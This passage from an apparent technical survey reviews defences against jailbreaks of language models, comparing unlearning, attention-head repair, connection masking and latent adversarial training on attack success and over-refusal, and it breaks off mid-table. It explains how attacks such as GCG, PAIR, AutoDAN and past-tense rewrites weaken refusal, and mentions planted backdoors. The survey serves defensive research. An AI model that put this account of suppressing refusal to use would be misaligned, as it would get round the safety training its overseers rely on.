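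$$P = I - VV^\top, \qquad W_{\text{edited}} = P\,W$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions to remove, and $W$ is the output matrix of an MLP. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier two-number example, but here it changes what each neuron adds to the activation. The edit needs no further training, but it applies to every prompt, including harmless ones. Any matrix the developer did not edit can still add to the activation along these directions.

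*CRISP* (2025) trains the weights instead. It selects SAE features that are more active on a target set of texts than on a retain set, then trains the model until those features stay weak on the target texts. With jailbreak prompts as the target texts, this would be almost literally selective forgetting. It would suit features that a template strengthens, but would do little about features that a template weakens, such as the top-ranked ones that CC-Delta restores on Llama.

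*EVA* (2026) treats an MLP as a memory in which an activation pattern, the key, retrieves a value. It solves a least-squares problem to find a change to the MLP's output matrix that makes harmful keys retrieve safe values. The keys come from the harmful part of the input, so the edit changes how the model responds to harmful content more than it changes the effect of the jailbreak template.

Whatever the method, some of the change can be lost when the model is saved. Developers usually train in 32-bit precision and release the weights in a 16-bit format, bf16, which stores fewer digits. Near 0.0123, bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00003 rounds back to the original weight. Any change below roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size can vanish this way. In two early runs by Proud and Fram, the saved models showed 2.3 to 7.2 times less forgetting than the same models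 during training, although part of that gap may come from running the saved copies in lower precision. Developers should therefore test the saved copy, especially if the edit changed the weights only slightly.

### Layer-AdvPatcher: unlearning at the layers that favour "Sure"

Projection needs a known direction, whereas Layer-AdvPatcher, a defence introduced in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (Ouyang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), starts from the model's output. Many jailbreaks succeed by getting the model to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", after which it tends to keep complying. Ouyang and colleagues observed that certain layers tend to produce such affirmative words when the prompt is harmful.

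The method first scores each layer by how much probability it puts on affirmative words after harmful prompts. To get these probabilities, a researcher passes the layer's activation straight to the model's output step, which computes probabilities for the next word as if that layer were the last. The method then edits the layers with high scores.

Ouyang and colleagues then push these layers further towards compliance so that the model writes a wider range of harmful answers, a step they call self-exposure. They use these answers as the forget set because a fixed collection of harmful text might miss some of the model's own weaknesses. Finally, they train the model to unlearn the answers by updating the selected layers, while other terms in the loss preserve its answers to harmless prompts.

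The results depend on the measure. Answers were rated less harmful, but on Mistral-7B the attack success rate rose from 41.35% to 58.65% under GCG, which uses gradients to search for suffixes, and from 62.50% to 75.00% under PAIR, which revises the prompt in response to the model's answers. The two measures can diverge if the success rate counts any answer without a refusal phrase. A model that had unlearned harmful text without learning to refuse might give vague or broken answers, which a judge would rate as less harmful but which would still count as successes. Such answers would probably be safer for a user, but the jailbreak wording would still keep the model from refusing.

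Ouyang and colleagues checked for side effects using MMLU and Just-Eval, which rates the quality of ordinary answers. They conclude that the method keeps the model as useful on harmless requests as other recent defences do.

Layer-AdvPatcher is only loosely selective. The affirmative opening is a late effect common to many jailbreaks, and it is also necessary for answering harmless requests, such as the one for a bake-sale notice. The forget set consists of harmful answers, so the unlearning partly targets content. The procedure includes no step to identify what a template changed earlier in the model.

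### ASGuard: a few attention heads behind one attack

A defence can be much more specific if it targets a single attack. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied an attack that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. They looked for the attention heads responsible. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each bring in different information from earlier text.

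Park and colleagues estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to its answer. They did this for requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and again for requests that it refused in both. They suspected that the attention heads that mattered only in the first group contributed to the jailbreak. Switching these heads off lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads lowered it by only one or two percentage points. The suspected heads therefore contribute to the jailbreak, but they account for less than a third of its success.

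Park and colleagues next rescaled the heads. Training finds a multiplier for each number in a head's output, and the developer can fold the multipliers $s$ into the weights that follow, since $(H \odot s)\,W = H\,(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W)$. Rescaling lowered the jailbreak success rate on Llama to 13%, but on Gemma-2-9B it also cut the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3. They therefore kept the rescaling on only while they fine-tuned the whole model to refuse past-tense requests, so that the model would have to learn a way of refusing that does not depend on the suspect heads.

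| Model | Past-tense ASR before | After | Over-refusal before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because models often refuse them, so an ordinary user would see a lower rate. Even so, the benchmark rate more than doubled on Llama and rose more than fivefold on Qwen. A model that refuses two-thirds of these prompts has become more cautious in general, although the repair preserved MMLU scores and Park and colleagues describe it as surgical. This caution could also explain why the edited Llama resisted attacks that the repair was not designed to stop. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal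 logic, fell from 30% to 15%.

More encouragingly, when Park and colleagues repeated their analysis on the edited Llama, most of the suspect heads no longer contributed to the past-tense jailbreak. Yet a probe could still read the prompt's tense from them, in one case slightly better than before (73.4% accuracy instead of 71.9%). The model still represented tense, which it needs, but tense no longer affected whether the model refused. If many jailbreak features also serve useful functions, this is probably the best outcome a defender can hope for, and "forgetting" is a misleading word for it.

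### JPU: why earlier unlearning left jailbreaks working

Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), by Wang and colleagues, targets many attacks and selects individual connections between neurons. Earlier defences trained models to unlearn harmful answers, but jailbreaks still worked. Wang and colleagues examined a Llama-2 model treated with one of these defences, Eraser. They used an importance score called SNIP, which estimates how much the model's error would change without a given weight, to identify the parameters that mattered most for plain harmful requests and those that mattered most for jailbreaks that still worked.

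In the middle layers, the two lists had little in common. The unlearning had changed the parameters used for plain harmful requests, but the successful jailbreaks relied on different ones. The two kinds of prompt converged only in later layers. Wang and colleagues infer that jailbreaks bypass the edited parameters, and that a defence should block the alternative route.

Part of the mismatch may arise because they looked only at jailbreaks that had survived the unlearning. Most jailbreaks that relied on the edited parameters would have stopped working and so dropped out of the sample. The finding still explains why the remaining attacks succeed, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks in general avoid the parameters that plain requests use.

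### Renewing the attacks and tracing their path

JPU repeats a cycle of three steps. It starts with a pool of about 200 jailbreaks: 66 that disguise the request as code, 66 made by mutating or rewriting templates, and 66 machine-generated suffixes. The requests all come from AdvB-Short, a set of 50 harmful ones.

In the first step, JPU draws a batch of prompts from the pool and measures how unlikely the current model is to respond with a standard refusal, such as "I cannot assist". It counts prompts with a loss above 0.5 on this refusal as working attacks. If the loss is averaged over tokens, this means the refusal's tokens have a typical probability below about 61%. JPU discards the other prompts, creates variants of the working ones, trains on both, and adds new effective prompts to the pool, so the attacks keep up with the model as it changes. The test is crude because a model that refuses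 in different words would also have a high loss.

In the second step, JPU looks for the connections that carry the attack. It takes the model's score for "Sure" as the first word of the answer and works backwards through the MLPs, giving each connection a flow score:

$$\mathrm{Flow} = |W| \cdot |A \odot \nabla A|$$

$W$ is the connection's weight and $A$ is the activation of its neuron. The gradient $\nabla A$ measures how quickly the score for "Sure" changes with that activation. The product $A \odot \nabla A$ therefore estimates how much the score would change if the activation were set to zero.

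Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a jailbreak, a gradient of 0.3, and a connection with weight 0.5. Silencing the neuron would lower the score for "Sure" by roughly $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, and the flow through the connection is $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$. JPU then computes the flow on ordinary text and subtracts it. If the activation there is 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the ordinary flow is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, which leaves 0.5. Another connection might have a larger flow on jailbreaks, 0.8, but also a flow of 0.75 on ordinary text. The difference is only 0.05, so JPU would rank this connection far lower and probably leave it unchanged.

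The subtraction makes the method selective and serves the same purpose as CC-Delta's filter for features that change in nearly every template. Because of the subtraction, JPU will tend to miss a jailbreak feature that ordinary prompts use heavily, such as the ability to play a character.

The score has two other limits. Because it uses absolute values, a neuron that lowers the score for "Sure" by 1.2 gets the same flow as one that raises it by 1.2, so the selection can include neurons that help the model refuse. Some jailbreaks also never produce "Sure". A jailbreak that asks for code may get an answer that starts with code, and other jailbreaks get a refusal followed by compliance.

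JPU uses a mask $m_t$ to select the connections with the largest differences, with ones for those connections and zeros for the rest. In the standard setting, it selects 0.05% of the connections.

### Changing the selected connections

JPU does not delete the selected connections, since Wang and colleagues expected this to damage the model without teaching it what to answer instead. In the third step, it trains them with a loss in three parts:

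$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in B_t}\big[L_h(x) + \beta\, L_s(H_{\text{curr}}, H_{\text{safe}})\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[L_u(x)\big]$$

$B_t$ is the current batch of attacks and $D_r$ is the retain set. $L_h$ rewards the model for giving a standard refusal. $L_s$ measures the distance between $H_{\text{curr}}$, the model's activations on the attack, and $H_{\text{safe}}$, the average of reference activations that represent safe behaviour. $L_u$ is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 4 and $\lambda$ to 1.

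The mask applies only to the part that deals with attacks. Writing $L_{\text{rect}}$ for that part and $\eta$ for the size of the training step, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{rect}} \odot m_t + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{util}}\big).$$

The retain term, $L_{\text{util}}$, can change any weight in the model, so the finished model can differ from the original everywhere. JPU trains only a small share of connections against attacks in each cycle, but it computes a new mask every time, so the total share may end up well above 0.05%.

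JPU is also less like forgetting than its name suggests. It uses jailbreaks to choose which weights to update, then updates them to make the model refuse. Because it generates new attacks against the current model, it resembles adversarial training limited to certain weights.

### Results on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Wang and colleagues tested JPU on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the source of the harmful requests in brackets. AIM is a persona template, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The decoding attack changes how the software samples the model's words without changing the request. The mixed set contains about 70,000 prompts from six methods.

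| Attack | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 with JPU | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 with JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (AdvBench) | 3.27 | 0.00 | 3.08 | 0.00 |
| AIM (AdvExtent) | 10.79 | 0.01 | 9.83 | 0.00 |
| GCG (AdvBench) | 11.54 | 0.58 | 9.04 | 0.96 |
| GCG (AdvExtent) | 4.08 | 0.24 | 3.60 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN (AdvBench) | 20.77 | 3.46 | 18.65 | 5.77 |
| AutoDAN (AdvExtent) | 27.10 | 11.59 | 24.46 | 11.15 |
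| Decoding (MaliciousInstruct) | 19.00 | 1.00 | 17.00 | 4.00 |
| Mixed set (AdvB-Short) | 21.15 | 4.44 | 16.43 | 12.20 |

JPU had the lowest rate in nearly every comparison with other defences, including the unlearning methods Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU, as well as circuit breakers, which redirect harmful activations. The exception was AutoDAN with AdvExtent requests on Llama 3, where CKU reached 9.83% and Safe Unlearning 10.79%.

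On the mixed set, JPU stopped about four-fifths of the previously successful attacks on Llama 2 but only about a quarter on Llama 3, where roughly 8,500 of the 70,000 prompts still worked. CKU did little better than no defence on Llama 3, with 14.10% of attacks succeeding, so the newer model seems harder to protect with this kind of method. Wang and colleagues ran all their ablations on Llama 2, so their choices of layers, mask size and attack pool may suit that model better.

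The side effects were small. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, scores fell from 6.31 to 6.24 on Llama 2 and from 8.10 to 7.98 on Llama 3, and scores on four of the five other tests barely changed on either model. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama 2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% (eight refusals to four) on Llama 3.

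These figures are good evidence that JPU doesn't work by making the model refuse more of everything, which is the obvious suspicion about ASGuard. They don't show that the mask is responsible, because training on the retain set may itself have made the models more willing to answer. Testing JPU with only the retain term would help separate the two effects.

### What the ablations support

The ablations remove or replace one part of JPU at a time. The success rate on the mixed set was 4.4% with the full method, 7.7% with a mask based on SNIP scores, and 20.0% with a random mask of the same size, which is almost as high as with no defence. The choice of connections therefore matters, but SNIP, a generic measure of importance, achieves most of the reduction. Tracing the path to "Sure" lowers the rate by about three more percentage points. Leaving out the pull towards safe activations raised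 the rate only to 4.9%.

The random mask is a weak control. Most connections in a large model have little influence on any given answer, so training one in 2,000 at random can hardly change what the model does. The comparison shows that JPU selects influential connections, but not that they are specific to jailbreaks. Testing that would require a mask of equally influential connections chosen using ordinary text. Training all the weights on the same renewed attacks would also show whether the mask improves the defence or mainly limits the side effects.

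Wang and colleagues varied the mask's size from 0.01% to 1%. Very small masks left the model open to attack and large ones lowered its general test scores, so the researchers chose 0.05% as the best compromise.

They also limited the mask to certain layers and tested three of the six attack methods in the mixed set. Editing only the first 11 layers left an average attack success rate of 23.1%, compared with 13.1% for the next ten layers, 10.8% for the last four, and 6.5% for the standard range, which runs from the middle of the model to the end. This fits the view that attacks start differently and converge later. It also suggests that JPU probably acts mostly on the shared late stage and much less on the features through which each template reaches it. This is likely anyway, because the selection method starts from "Sure" at the output.

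### How much training and test have in common

JPU's claim to stop diverse attacks rests mainly on the mixed set, which is very close to the training data. The appendices show that both the attack pool and the mixed set use the AdvB-Short requests. Five of the six attack methods in the mixed set also supplied the pool. The sixth, JailBroken, contributes 24 of the 1,481 templates and suffixes, or 1.6%.

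The published version of the paper states that there is no overlap with the evaluation data, because the test prompts are complete jailbreaks and not bare harmful questions. But the pool also consists of complete jailbreaks, so this doesn't rule out overlap. The exact templates may well differ, since Wang and colleagues describe those in the pool as held out. Even so, a model could do well on the mixed set by learning to refuse 50 particular requests or to recognise five attack methods. The 4.44% on Llama 2 therefore mostly measures resistance to known methods and requests. On Llama 3, more than 12% of the attacks still worked, even in this favourable test.

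The results for JailBroken alone are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how often its prompts succeeded on the undefended model. With the full method, 3.2% of them succeeded on Llama 2. Editing only the first 11 layers gave nearly the same result, 4.2%, although those layers were the worst choice on average across the attacks. The advantage of editing later layers may therefore not extend to JailBroken.

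Other parts of the evaluation are better tests of performance under new conditions. The requests in AdvExtent and MaliciousInstruct come from outside the pool, and the decoding attack is unlike anything in it, so the drop from 19% to 1% on Llama 2 probably reflects a real improvement. However, a decoding attack involves no jailbreak wording, so it mainly tests whether the model firmly refuses plain requests. Among the separately tested attacks, AutoDAN kept the highest success rates. It is not in the pool, although a related method is.

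Wang and colleagues came closest to testing on a held-out type of attack in an ablation that varied the pool. They trained Llama 2 with only the code disguises, then with all three types, and each time compared a fixed pool with one renewed during training. They tested three attack methods: CodeChameleon, a code disguise; AutoDAN-Turbo, in which a language model develops its own attack strategies; and GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates written by people.

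| Attack pool in training | CodeChameleon | AutoDAN-Turbo | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 63.7% | 16.4% |
| Code disguises only, fixed | 15.2% | 33.1% | 13.2% |
| Code disguises only, renewed | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| All three types, fixed | 5.4% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| All three types, renewed | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.7% |

In the rows with code disguises only, the other two methods are of a type the defence had not seen. GPTFuzzer almost stopped working when JPU renewed the pool. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by about half, and renewal made little difference to it until the pool contained attacks of its type. So the protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but how far depends heavily on the attack. The requests came from the same 50 throughout, which probably makes the defence look more effective in all the figures than it is.

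### Whether anyone can find the right parameters

Every method described here assumes that it has found the parameters responsible, and there is no independent way to check. Comparing the importance score used to locate a feature with a second score shows only whether the two agree. Wang and colleagues found that jailbreak paths overlapped less with harmful ones after JPU, but they traced the paths with the same technique from which they had derived the flow score.

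In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by choosing in advance which weights would store the information. They divided invented people into six groups and trained 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on the people's personal details, letting each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing methods to unlearn three of the groups and checked which weights had changed.

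The methods were barely better than chance at changing the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, had an AUC of 0.515, meaning that a weight that stored the addresses had a 51.5% chance of showing a stronger sign of unlearning than one that did not. Yet SimNPO stopped the model from giving out the addresses almost as effectively as a method that was given the correct weights, which had an AUC of 0.915. A model can therefore stop giving out information even when the edit changed the wrong weights.

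The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the edited models on other people's details. More of the forgotten email addresses came back after SimNPO than after the edit to the correct weights. But the two methods were equally resistant for phone numbers and driving licences, so editing the correct weights doesn't always help.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had already challenged the idea that unlearning works by changing a particular set of parameters. In their controlled experiments, effective unlearning did not strictly depend on changing one fixed set. This is compatible with the results on personal details, because Boglioni and colleagues forced the information into known weights, whereas an ordinary model may spread it so widely that many different edits can stop the same output. A jailbreak feature could well be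 spread out like this, since nothing in training confines it to one place. JPU's mask would then be one of several workable choices, and attacks could get around it, as they did with Eraser.

More recent tests don't favour localization either. Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating the weights or features behind a piece of knowledge or a skill, and none clearly beat edits made without that information. They also found a conflict between precision and durability when removing Perl programming from an 8-billion-parameter model. Edits to a single layer reached their target with acceptable damage in all five runs, while edits to three or more layers did so in at most two of five. But after each of the five single-layer edits, retraining on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill. Broader edits often damaged a neighbouring skill, Bash scripting, before they had removed enough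 Perl. The runs also differed in which layers they changed and how strongly, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of these differences.

Where an edit falls in the model's processing may matter as much as how narrow it is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. It warns that tracing back from the output may favour the second group, leaving the fact retrievable when the question is asked differently. Similarly, an edit against jailbreaks could weaken the components that produce "Sure" while the jailbreak template still suppresses refusal at an earlier stage.

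The approach of Boglioni and colleagues could be adapted to test this directly. Researchers could train a small model so that one chosen template weakens refusal through a known set of weights, then check whether JPU's flow score identifies those weights. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, so success would prove little. But if the score missed even the planted weights, researchers would have little reason to trust the masks it produces for real jailbreaks.

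## Training a model to withstand disturbed features

A developer can also leave a jailbreak feature in place and train the model to refuse even when something disturbs that feature. During training, an algorithm changes the model's activations on a harmful request, roughly as a jailbreak might, and the developer updates the weights until the model refuses anyway. Barez and colleagues suggest both this kind of training and selective forgetting.

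In the charity example, the character template would still weaken the refusal signal, but the trained model would no longer need that signal at full strength. This is forgetting only in the sense that the model stops depending on the feature. The feature remains, and a probe could still find it, just as Park and colleagues could still read a prompt's tense from the attention heads they had repaired. The model can therefore still play characters, and the defender doesn't have to find the features behind each jailbreak. However, the protection may not extend to disturbances unlike those in training.

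### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training alternates between searching for prompts that make the model fail and training the model on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the basic defence against jailbreaks, but warns that it is not enough alone. The search is slow because text consists of discrete tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead searches the model's activations, where an algorithm can follow gradients to a harmful change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) points out that this can expose weaknesses without finding a prompt that triggers them.

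Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at one layer. The first part, $f$, turns a prompt into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into an answer. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

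$\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the desired answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. For each prompt, the algorithm searches for the disturbance $\delta_i$ that makes this error as large as possible. It takes several steps along the gradient and shortens $\delta_i$ whenever its length exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. It then updates the weights to reduce the error under that disturbance, and repeats the search against the updated model. After training, the model runs without any disturbance.

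In the earlier two-number example, the direction was $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the harmful request at $(3, 5)$ scored 5.8 along it. The two harmless requests scored 0.8 and 2. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4, and $\epsilon$ is 3. The most damaging disturbance is $-3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-1.8, -2.4)$, which moves the harmful request to $(1.2, 2.6)$ and lowers its score to 2.8, so the model complies.

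Training can correct this by teaching the model to use other signs of harm, or by lowering the cut-off to 2.5. The lower cut-off works for these requests but could cause over-refusal, because a harmless question that sounds dangerous might score 3 and the model would now refuse it. With $\epsilon$ at 6, the harmful request would score −0.2, below both harmless ones, so no cut-off would separate it from them. Developers also have to choose how strong to make the disturbances in practice. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) warns that strong disturbances can distort activations throughout the network and make the model's answers worse, while weak ones don't challenge the model enough.

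Some disturbances produce activations that no prompt can. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the training may cover failures that nobody has found by searching through prompts. To keep the disturbances from being too unrealistic, they clip each activation to the range of values seen in the current batch.

Their experiments gave mixed support. They compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs and with random disturbances of the same size. On an image classifier facing 18 held-out attack methods, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary and attacked accuracy by 68% more than adversarial training did. On a text classifier, the difference was only 1.1%. They also planted backdoors, hidden responses to a trigger word, in Llama-2-7B-chat. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than adversarial training with one dataset and less effectively with another, and in some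 settings all three kinds of training strengthened them. Casper and colleagues found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and did not test it on jailbreaks.

### Aiming the disturbance at a harmful answer

This first form of LAT is untargeted, because the disturbance only has to make the desired answer less likely. It may push the model towards nonsense, which is of little use for preventing jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form in which the disturbance makes a particular harmful answer more likely. Assogba and colleagues, who used LAT as a comparison for their own defence, combine the two aims:

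$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert < 6} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde y$ is a harmful answer to the same request. The disturbance makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely, and the training then reverses both effects.

Sheshadri and colleagues needed a refusal and a harmful answer for every harmful request, and they generated all of these with other language models. They disturbed the activations only at the prompt's tokens, at four layers, with a separate limit on the disturbance at each layer. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

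On Llama-3-8B, they compared this training with refusal training on the same kind of data without disturbances:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Disturbing the features clearly helped, since refusal training alone made the PAIR attack more successful. The side effects were small by the measures used. MMLU scores fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

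However, the last column comes from a version that also disturbed the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so disturbing the hidden layers may not account for all of the improvement. On Llama 2, disturbing only the embeddings had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%. Untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted form against some attacks and much worse against others. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand.

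### Removing the refusal direction during training

LAT has to search for a new disturbance for every prompt. Yu and colleagues avoid the search in a method called refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They had found that four different attacks all weakened the refusal signal, so they remove the refusal direction from the activations and train the model to refuse without it. In simplified notation, the loss is

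$$L = p\,\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\big[\ell(y \mid x, h')\big] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\big[\ell(y \mid x, h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\ell(y \mid x, h)\big].$$

$D_h$ contains harmful requests with refusals, and $D_u$ contains harmless requests with helpful answers. As before, $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts the answer. Training removes the refusal direction with probability $p$, and $h'$ denotes the resulting activations. Because training changes the model, Yu and colleagues recompute the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

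In the two-number example, removing the direction moves both the harmful request at $(3, 5)$ and the harmless request at $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.48, 0.36)$. The two requests are then identical, so the model could not learn to tell them apart. A real activation has thousands of other dimensions, and ReFAT forces the model to use them to detect harm.

Because ReFAT removes the direction only from harmful requests, a model could learn the shortcut of refusing whenever its score along the direction is unnaturally close to zero. In one test that set the score to its average for harmless requests instead of zero, the trained models still refused most harmful requests, which counts against this explanation.

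Yu and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The last column gives the results of the test that resets the refusal score.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Refusal score reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
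| Targeted LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

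ReFAT's lead in the last column is unsurprising, because it trains on nearly the same disturbance. The results for GCG and PAIR are more informative, because ReFAT used no prompts from either attack yet reduced their success far more than refusal training did on all three models. This supports the view that these attacks depend partly on weakening the refusal signal. Against human-written templates, refusal training produced most of the improvement on Mistral and all of it on Gemma.

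Neither LAT nor ReFAT was consistently better on Llama, and the comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained. ReFAT needs much less compute, with about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for each ordinary training step, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

Knowledge scores fell by at most 0.7 points. Llama and Gemma answered about the same share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts as before, while Mistral's share fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. These prompts came from XSTest, and the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, so the test probably underestimates over-refusal on prompts from other sources.

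Some GCG strings still worked on the trained Llama, often by making it switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to computing the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and they recommend using more varied ones.

### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses artificial activations that stand in for jailbreaks and are produced without jailbreak prompts. The method doesn't rely on ReFAT's assumption that a jailbreak weakens one known signal, or on targeted LAT's assumption that a jailbreak leads to one of the harmful answers in the training data.

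The idea comes from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which describes an interpretability method for learning vectors that, when added at an early layer, change the later activations as much as possible. The method doesn't specify what the change should be. Some of the vectors overrode a model's safety training.

The defence adds such vectors to the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses. Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), a summary of the full paper, gives the formula

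$$h_{\text{adv}} = h_r + R\,v,$$

where $h_r$ is the activation for a refused request, $v$ is one of the learned vectors and $R$ sets how far to move along it.

The model's own weights don't change. The developer trains a small additional network, $\phi$, that gives every activation a single number, $f_\phi(h)$. While the model runs, the defence moves each activation in the direction that raises this number fastest, and repeats the step several times:

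$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla_h f_\phi(h)$$

The function $f_\phi$ has high values for refused requests. Training makes its gradient close to zero around harmless requests and large around simulated jailbreaks. The defence would therefore hardly change the activations for a harmless request such as one for a bake-sale notice, whereas CC-Delta adds the same vector to every request. Training alternates between searching for vectors that lead to points where the gradient is too small and increasing the gradient at those points.

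*Steering Beyond the Support* is a suppression method, but it belongs with LAT because it trains against artificial disturbances. It also addresses the main difficulty with unseen attacks, which is that a defence built from known jailbreaks may work only on those. AlphaSteer, for example, is a steering method that learns from jailbreak examples. According to Papernotes, it reduced harm ratings on Mistral-7B to between 1.8 and 8.4 out of 100 for the attack families in its training data, but ratings exceeded 30 for families it had not seen. *Steering Beyond the Support* trains on no jailbreaks, so every attack in its tests is unfamiliar.

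The tests used GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and three other attacks. The average harm rating fell from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama-3-8B, from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral-7B and from 33.3 to 4.5 on Qwen-2.5-7B. LAT reached 5.1, 6.7 and 5.8, so the new method was only slightly safer. According to Papernotes, the larger difference was in over-refusal. The new method refused 16% to 23% of harmless borderline prompts, compared with 30% to 80% for LAT and circuit breakers.

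On Mistral, the defence lowered the average harm rating of GCG strings from 63.3 to 7.1. Two tests then let the attacker adjust to the defence. The rating rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised the string against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also tried to flatten the slope, but both ratings were still well below 63.3.

The paper also measured how closely the simulated activations resemble real jailbreaks. For each attack, it found the main directions along which real jailbreak activations vary and calculated

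$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\lVert P h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

$P$ keeps only the part of a simulated activation $h$ that lies along those directions. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and real jailbreaks vary only in the first number, the coverage is $3^2/(3^2 + 4^2) = 9/25$, or 36%. Coverage rose during training for all six attacks while the harm ratings fell. This is only weak evidence that the two are connected, since almost anything that improves during training would show the same pattern. When the simulated jailbreaks had to make the model begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is", coverage soon stopped rising and the harm ratings remained higher, which is stronger evidence. Varied disturbances thus seem to protect better than ones that all aim at the same opening.

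### Later tests of the older methods

In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to the model's weights in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They learned 64 vectors at layer 10 and measured the average change each one caused at layer 20. These changes form the columns of a matrix, $C$, and they searched for vectors that maximise its nuclear norm, $\lVert C \rVert_*$, the sum of its singular values. The norm grows when the changes are larger and when they point in more varied directions. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

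The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under each of the vectors, and to answer harmless requests as before under the same vectors. This prevents the model from treating the disturbance itself as a reason to refuse, a shortcut that ReFAT's training allows.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT and ReFAT. The table shows average harm ratings out of 100 for six attacks, the rating for CodeChameleon (which disguises requests as code), and the share of harmless borderline prompts that each model refused.

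| Model and training | Six attacks | Code disguise | Over-refusal |
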